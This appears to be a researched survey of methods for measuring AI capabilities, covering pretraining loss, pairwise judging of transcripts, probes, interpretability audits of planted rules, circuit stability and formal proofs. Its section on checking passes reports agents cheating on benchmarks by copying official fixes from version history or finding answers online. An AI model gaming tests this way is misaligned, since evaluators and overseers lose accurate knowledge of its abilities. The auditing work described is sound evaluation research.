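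Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He argues that loss is a much better guide to capability than training compute, because algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs in training.

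As algorithms improve, the same amount of training compute reaches a lower loss. If each year's methods needed a third of the compute that the previous year's needed to reach the same loss, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs would match a run of $9\times10^{25}$ FLOPs from two years earlier. Compute is therefore a poor way to compare models from different years or from developers with different methods, though it can still help predict the results of a larger run with the same methods. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOPs in any one run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

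Laws in California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs of training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that AI laws around the world largely assume that more pretraining is the way to make models more capable.

### What loss leaves out

Loss describes a model before *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

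| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, share a loss of 0.279 but score between 130 and 140.5.

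Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of models' recent progress is not explained by lower loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch index from its release date and its loss before post-training. Among models with equal loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress would therefore have continued at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

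The timing of progress also differs between the two measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the Epoch index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models emerged. OpenAI's loss changed little in those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes only a small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index showed a matching change. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss hardly changes. A model's loss does not depend on how long it reasons before answering or which tools it is later given.

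OpenAI's test set consists of code, and critics have objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters for open models, using web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, though correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. His main result hardly changed with the choice of text.

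Losses from different developers are not directly comparable even on the same text, because their models may divide it into tokens differently. If a model's total surprise over a passage is 80, its loss is 0.8 when the passage contains 100 tokens and 1.0 when it contains 80. Ivanov corrected for this. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's figures may not be corrected for such differences.

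Pachocki hopes that developers will agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would give developers a reason to raise a model's loss without making it less capable, and they would give up little by doing so because customers do not pay for low loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan describes subtler methods, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining.

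Even when a loss is measured honestly and precisely, it does not show which tasks a model can do. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But the connection between loss and mathematics became clear only afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

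An average over all text can also hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the probability a model assigns to the right token there rises from 1% to 90%. Its overall loss falls by only $\ln(90)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00045, far too small to notice on OpenAI's chart. An evaluator could measure the loss on just the text that requires the skill, but would first have to know which skill to look for.

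## Transcripts of tasks already solved

A transcript records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use on a particular task, whereas loss averages over everything in a text. Two models can solve the same item in very different ways, and evaluators have tried to use these differences to predict which model would do better on harder items. They also read transcripts to check whether recorded passes and failures are real.

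### Predicting results on harder items

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, recreates saturation using older models, whose results on harder items are already known.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group. They used each group (the *references*) to predict the abilities of the next (the *targets*). The main results cover the abilities of 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

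An item counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all got it right. The researchers used the remaining, harder items to measure each model's ability with item response theory. The prediction methods had to estimate the target models' abilities from only correct transcripts on up to 100 easy items per domain, so they had to rely on how the models solved the items.

In *pairwise judging*, a language model reads a task and two correct transcripts, then predicts which transcript came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case the order affects its choice. The judge is one of the three strongest reference models, so it can be weaker than the models it judges.

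The judge also compares the references with one another. Their abilities are known, so these comparisons show how often the judge prefers the better model for a given gap in ability. If it prefers a target over a reference of ability $\theta_r$ in $w$ out of $n$ verdicts, the estimate of the target's ability is

$$\hat\theta=\theta_r+\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{w+1}{n-w+1},$$

where $k$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. Suppose a one-point gap between references gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the better model, so $k=\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the judge prefers the target in 79 of 98 verdicts, the fraction is 80/20, or odds of 4 to 1, which puts the target two points above that reference. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates over all references and benchmarks, drawn slightly towards the references' average ability.

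The study compared pairwise judging with three other methods. In *absolute scoring*, a judge rates each transcript separately from 1 to 10. A second method measures surface features, such as length, hedging words and the number of tool calls. The third uses embeddings of the transcripts. All three use the references to learn how these measurements relate to ability. The baseline, which stands for what saturated scores alone can show, gives every target the references' average ability. The mean squared errors were:

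| Method | All domains | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Surface features | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Pairwise judging's squared error was 5.3 times lower than the baseline's, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.5. If a model has a 50% chance on an item with a discrimination of 1, overestimating its ability by 0.5 points gives a forecast of 62%, while overestimating it by 1.2 points gives 77%. But on the study's main statistical test, which also penalises unstable predictions, pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

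One of the study's examples suggests why comparing transcripts works better than rating them. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both correctly answered a question on quantum mechanics. In absolute scoring, the judge gave both answers 6 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it chose GLM-5.2's answer whichever came first, because GLM-5.2 had derived the result in detail while gpt-oss-20b had mostly recalled it. But the derivation contained a mistake that the judge missed, so the judge apparently rewarded GLM-5.2 for including a derivation, whether or not it was correct. Developers could probably train a weak model to write out derivations, so the method might stop working if they began to optimise for it.

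### How strong the result is

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In coding, the average ability of the study's models rose by about one point between late 2025 and early 2026, and by at least as much in the previous half-year. A forecaster who assumed this trend would continue could have removed most of the baseline's error for early 2026 without reading any transcripts.

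The late 2025 results are better evidence for pairwise judging. The eight targets differed so much in coding ability that assigning each one the group's true average would have produced a mean squared error of about 0.6. Pairwise judging's error was 0.17, so the judge was separating strong models from weak ones.

The easy items were also not fully saturated, because weaker references and some targets failed some of them. An evaluator could learn from those failures, which the baseline ignores. On only the items that every reference and target had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, where the method did worse than the baseline.

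The method therefore seems to work best on long tasks with many steps, where correct solutions can differ more. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as science and mathematics transcripts did, but the reverse was not true. Judging six months' worth of models cost $55 to $105, far less than building a new set of hard tasks.

### Failure on the first reasoning models

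The method failed badly on the study's first reasoning models, from early 2025. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The predictions for those five were 2.1 to 3.0 points too low. If the method predicted that one of these models had a 50% chance of solving an item with a discrimination of 1, the model's real chance would be between 89% and 95%.

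The judge and all the references came from late 2024, and none of them was a reasoning model. The long reasoning text may have confused the judge, but this can't be the whole explanation, because removing it still left an error of 3.37. The size of the improvement doesn't fully explain the failure either, because errors in the main results did not grow as targets moved further beyond the strongest reference. More likely, the new training had changed how a model's way of working related to its ability.

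Such failures are hard to anticipate, because an evaluator may not know that a new model differs in kind from the references. Using recent references helps. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. But the early-2025 predictions also used references from the previous half-year and still missed a large jump in ability, which would have falsely reassured an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities.

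### When providers hide the reasoning

Many providers of closed models don't show users the full reasoning. To find out how much this matters, the researchers removed one part of every transcript at a time and repeated the pairwise judging. They used 40 easy items per domain for this test, so the errors for full transcripts differ slightly from those above:

| Domain | Full transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use | Baseline |
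|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | No tools used | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | No tools used | 1.32 |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.39 |

Without the reasoning, predictions in coding and cybersecurity were much worse but still beat the baseline, while those in science became worse than the baseline. The increase in prediction error in mathematics was not statistically significant. Tool use makes up about half of the transcripts in both coding and cybersecurity, but removing it hurt predictions only in cybersecurity. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain.

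The researchers also tested six closed models in coding, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the reasoning hidden for all models. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. This is encouraging, but the baseline assumed that each of these models was only as good as an average open model from late 2025. The method also works fairly well in coding even when the reasoning is hidden, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would work for closed models in science.

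Providers can give evaluators more access than ordinary users have. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

### Checking whether passes and failures are real

Pairwise judging assumes that a transcript marked correct contains a real solution, but agents sometimes pass by finding a copy of the answer or exploiting the scoring. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three agent benchmarks. On one benchmark, they found eight cases of an agent getting the benchmark's own answers online. They also found obstacles such as crashing browsers or missing files in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though they couldn't tell whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded. They had to discard their results on a fourth benchmark, after spending about $1,000 on the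 runs, because the official agent software included test questions among its worked examples.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much such problems can change a score. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. In some of these tasks, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow. The usual measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. Across 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% once the researchers excluded the faulty ones, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

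This correction could only raise the score, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults by examining failures, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed. They could easily have missed tasks that were too easy to pass. Their list is still fairly credible, because it includes 20 of the 24 tasks that Amazon researchers had flagged in an earlier review.

Corrections are sometimes smaller. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking.

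In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) instead reviewed passing runs, 3,810 of them across five agent benchmarks, for evidence of deliberate cheating, so their audit could only lower scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, they compared two Anthropic models on 49 tasks that both had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of them, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The most common method was to copy the official fix from the project's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible.

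The rate fell to 11% of passed tasks for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The agents' access to the version history and the internet may have differed between runs, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better behaviour.

A model that cheats on a task may still be able to solve it without cheating. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, and the audit confirmed cheating by Fable 5.1 on at most four of them. Counting cheated passes as failures may therefore underestimate a model, but counting them as successes may greatly overestimate it. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheated attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

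The language models that read transcripts also make mistakes. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, but manual checks confirmed only 23. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reported better results for detecting cheating. Its judge flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating, though this figure doesn't show how often it would flag a run that didn't involve cheating. Luo and colleagues' judges matched human verdicts on all 31 runs where two human reviewers agreed, but the reviewers disagreed on another eight, which were probably harder to judge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses language models to search for cheating, but has people confirm each successful case before reporting it.

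Once an audit finds a shortcut, the benchmark's maintainers can block it, but they need new runs to check that the repair worked. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the version history, and the original exploit failed when repeated. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and one of seven new attempts found it.

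## Predictions made from a model's internal activity

A transcript shows what a model wrote while working towards an answer, but not the computation that produced the text. Many researchers hope that understanding this computation will help them predict a model's answers on questions nobody has tested it on. For example, a model that adds by carrying digits should handle sums it has never seen, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums should fail on them. Researchers have tested this idea with methods ranging from simple statistical predictors to mathematical proofs.

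### Probes that predict correctness

The simplest method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. This doesn't require understanding the model's computation. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only its activations before it began to answer. The paper tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

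A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. The researchers took the list from one layer at the last token of each question. They averaged the lists for questions that the model answered correctly, averaged those for questions it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, $w$, is a direction that points from typical failures towards typical successes. If $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations $h$ gets the score

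$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The midpoint is (2, 1), and only the first activation matters because the second has the same average in both cases. A question with activations (2.6, 5) scores 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, and a positive score predicts a correct answer.

The researchers trained each probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with an assessor that used only the text of the question, and with the model's own stated confidence. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking:

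| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Plain sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

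On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models, so an evaluator who stays within one subject may not need activations. When the subject changed, the probe beat both alternatives in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject (the middle four rows). The assessor had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, which helps little with other subjects, such as cities.

On GSM8K, the trivia probe's predictions were close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this as a difference between factual recall and arithmetic, but the same probes did well on plain sums, so the difficulty seems to come from problems with several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted GSM8K results reasonably well, so the activations contain useful information about these problems that a probe trained on trivia does not detect. An evaluator who hopes to predict success on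 a new kind of task without marked answers from that task may therefore need to obtain some first.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and coding problems. One of their models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how long it reasons. The probe again used activations from before the model began to write, and it predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. As a baseline, the researchers used a predictor based on the words in the question:

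| Reasoning setting | Accuracy in mathematics | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe's predictions got worse as the model improved. One likely reason is that a model that reasons at length does much of its reasoning after the probe has made its prediction. The probe also had fewer failures to learn from when the model was 92% accurate. A non-linear probe scored 0.76 at the high setting, so the model's internal activity still contained some information that a linear probe could not capture. But the non-linear probe scored only 0.67 at the medium setting, so it was not a reliable fix.

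On a set of school competition problems with known student results, the activations predicted how hard the problems were for students better than how hard they were for the model. At the high setting, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how hard students found each problem and 0.40 with how often the model solved it. The second figure is low partly because the researchers estimated the model's success rate from only five attempts per problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues still matched their best model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost by using the probes to send each problem to a suitable model.

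### Attention patterns and unfamiliar data

A correctness probe estimates a model's chance of success but doesn't explain why it would succeed or fail. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rule a model would follow on inputs unlike any in its training data. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())", while every invalid string failed both conditions. A model could therefore get a perfect score by either counting brackets or checking that they nest.

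The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 strings of this type. All 270 models had scored at least 99% on familiar data, so no benchmark drawn from that data could have separated them. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected nearly all of them. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although none of them had relied on this shortcut for familiar strings.

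Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in the models' *attention heads*. At each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the positions so far and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. In "())(", the third symbol is a violation of nesting because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. When the model reached the end of a string, some heads gave consistently more weight to violations than to other positions, and others gave consistently less. The researchers counted a model as having a hierarchical head if at least one head showed one of these patterns on 80% or more of the relevant familiar strings.

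Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But the researchers detected such a head in only 68% of the models that did so.

They also compared the marker with information that is much easier to obtain, the settings used to train each model, such as its number of layers. When they split the models at random, the training settings alone predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. When they instead held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the settings did little better than guessing, at 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73. Looking inside a model was therefore most useful when there were no closely similar models to compare it with, as is usually the case when evaluating a new kind of model.

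The same approach worked less well for 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that correctly moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 59 models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary, 76% mostly used the correct rule. Judging by the reported figures, about 67% of all 79 models did, so models with such a head were only modestly more likely than average to use the correct rule.

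The explanation for the predictions was also less well supported than the predictions themselves. A quarter of the heads of the most common hierarchical type switched to the opposite preference on unfamiliar strings, and interventions suggest that heads of this type work against the nesting rule rather than implement it. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that a pattern can be a reliable sign of a rule without being its cause, just as red hair can predict a person's response to painkillers. The argument is sound, but such a sign has to be calibrated on other models. The researchers had hundreds of models whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could check, and had designed the task to allow two rules. Someone with a single large model and no list of candidate rules has neither advantage.

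### Planted rules and the elicitation confounder

A large model can often explain its own behaviour, which makes it harder to tell what an interpretability tool has contributed. Suppose an auditor investigates a model with such a tool, also asks the model questions, and discovers that the model follows a hidden rule. The discovery may have come from the tool or from the model's answers. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder*. To remove it, they controlled how many of the model's answers the auditor saw and how truthfully the model explained them.

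Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input described ten fields, such as a car's colour, age and price. They trained each copy to follow its own randomly generated decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. For example, a copy might answer yes only for new cars under $40,000. The researchers kept only the copies that followed their tree more than 95% of the time.

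A third of the copies learned to give the true reason after each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule did not use. The rest had no training in explanation. An auditor, which was itself a language model, saw ten random inputs with the copy's decisions, and in most cases the output of one tool for the same ten inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a second language model applied that rule to the other 90 inputs in the test set. The percentages of decisions they predicted correctly were:

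| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

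When copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the representation of each input word changed slightly. Relevance patching refines this calculation. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can label, and circuit tracing follows the influence of these features through the network.

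Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Once the auditor has the observed decisions, the explanation and the new input, some uncertainty about the model's decision remains. If the tool's output carries an amount of information $I$ about that decision beyond what the auditor already has, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2}.$$

$I$ is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and a tool that only repeats information already in the explanation can't improve it at all.

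This limit applies to an ideal auditor. A real auditor may miss patterns in the ten decisions, and a tool can help by pointing them out. A simple program with no access to the model's internals generated many decision trees, kept those that matched the ten decisions and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as plain gradients. The program had an advantage because its design correctly assumed that the rule was a decision tree, but its results suggest that part of the gradient methods' gain over the language model alone could have come from better use of the same ten decisions.

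The evidence for a real internal signal is stronger when the task is to identify which fields the rule uses. Without explanations, the auditor with relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, compared with 68.0 for the decision-tree program and 61.6 for the auditor without a tool. For rules with four fields, the gap between the auditors with and without relevance patching was 22.7 points, but the gap in predicted decisions was under 4. An auditor can know that price matters without knowing the price at which the decision changes, and a four-field tree has 15 such decision points. More examples would help the auditor find these points, although the advantage of relevance patching was largest when the auditor had fewer examples, at about 10 points with only three.

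To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined the scores each tool gave to the fields in the car-purchase models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and about 2% for the logit lens, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended only on the field's identity, so the scores mostly reflected the presence of the word "price" in the input and not its effect on the decision.

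The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve on these methods for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, its best method beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed at auditing real models. This is a reasonable warning, but the setting may be unfavourable to some tools. For example, other researchers had built the sparse autoencoders for Gemma before the rules were planted, so there was no reason to expect them to contain features for those rules. They might do better on behaviour that a model learned in its original training. The results also come from one small model whose inputs list every relevant field by name.

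### Unstable circuits

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is supposed to account for a particular behaviour. If it does, researchers who repeat the search for a circuit on similar data should find roughly the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used simple behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a date range with a later year.

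The usual search for a circuit estimates how much the output would change if a connection in the network carried the value it has on an altered prompt. It scores every connection by averaging these estimates over many prompts, and the connections with the highest scores form the circuit. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same data. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each with that overlap would share about 14.

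Changing the method had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of the search for the later-year behaviour found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains some of this, since the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. But the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well (each gave a different answer from the full model on roughly 20% of inputs), so an evaluator would have no obvious reason to prefer either as the explanation.

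Part of the instability comes from the model. Even when calculated exactly, the effect of a typical connection in GPT-2 varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast approximations needed for larger models added more noise, and the variation then often exceeded the average effect.

Across the resampled data, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so predicting behaviour from such a circuit would be unreliable even on familiar prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They also point out that their measure treats all connections as equally important, so a circuit's core could be stable even if its peripheral connections change. They tested only one family of search methods, although they expect others to have the same problem.

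### Proofs of performance

A good enough explanation of how a model works could support a proof about its behaviour on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the weights of very small models to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

Researchers trained 151 models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single layer with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. They found that the weight the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and that the head then copies the number with the most weight.

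There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one valid proof is to run the model on all of them. Knowledge of the mechanism allows shorter proofs. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, for example, the proof can check a much smaller set of inputs with at most three different numbers in each, and extend the result to the rest by a mathematical argument. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

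| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third loses far more, because a proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts of a model can each shift its output by up to 1 unit in either direction. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go either way, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of about 3. But if we don't know how the parts interact, the proof has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained noise as a central obstacle, and it gets worse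 as a model gains more parts.

Later work has improved the proofs more than it has increased the size of the models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, and obtains guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of these networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to build a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in several layers using a shared set of features. The proof would need to allow for extra error wherever several features affect the same neuron.

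Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited kind of statement. They can certify, for example, that the words receiving the most attention in a given input stay the same under every sufficiently small change to it. This guarantee is stronger than what inspecting that input alone can show, but it covers only similar inputs and concerns the model's attention rather than whether its answers are right.

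The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has set a stricter standard. For ARC, an explanation of a model is an estimate of its loss derived from how the model works. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented test models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, whereas the models that people want to evaluate have billions. The largest test model that the researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 had failed.

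### Who has access to a model's internals

The experiments on probes, planted rules and circuits used models whose weights anyone can download, and the rest used small models the researchers had trained themselves. The developer of a closed model has full access and decides what outsiders can see. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and in January 2026 *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported that they also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

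The methods in this section need different levels of access to the model. A correctness probe needs only activations, which the paper classes as grey-box access. The gradient methods that did best in Pando need white-box access, and a compact proof needs the weights themselves. A developer could therefore let outsiders use probes without giving them the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. The paper proposes three levels of access, and suggests that white-box access might suit models much more capable than their predecessors, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or use an unrestricted version of the model to cause harm. Even the probabilities a model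 gives to each word can reveal details of its size and design. One compromise is an interface that runs the evaluator's analysis on the developer's computers and returns the results without releasing the weights.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies had committed by September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. That access may cover only documents, staff and internal test results, so it does not necessarily let evaluators record a model's activations.

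## Retesting a model after changing its weights or activations

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also change the model slightly and test it again. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, then answers 75 correctly after training on one worked example. One example contains almost none of the chemistry needed for the other questions, so the model probably had most of that knowledge already, and the first score understated what it could do.

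If the training had used 50,000 chemistry problems, the same rise could mean that the model had learned new chemistry. To tell whether training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one, evaluators can use very little data, train on unrelated data, or make the same change to comparison models. Each of these controls can mislead when used alone.

### How much information the training supplies

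Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn "very little data" into a number of bits. A model trains on $n$ examples in sequence, and $\ell_i$ is its loss on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that answer. $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-nL.$$

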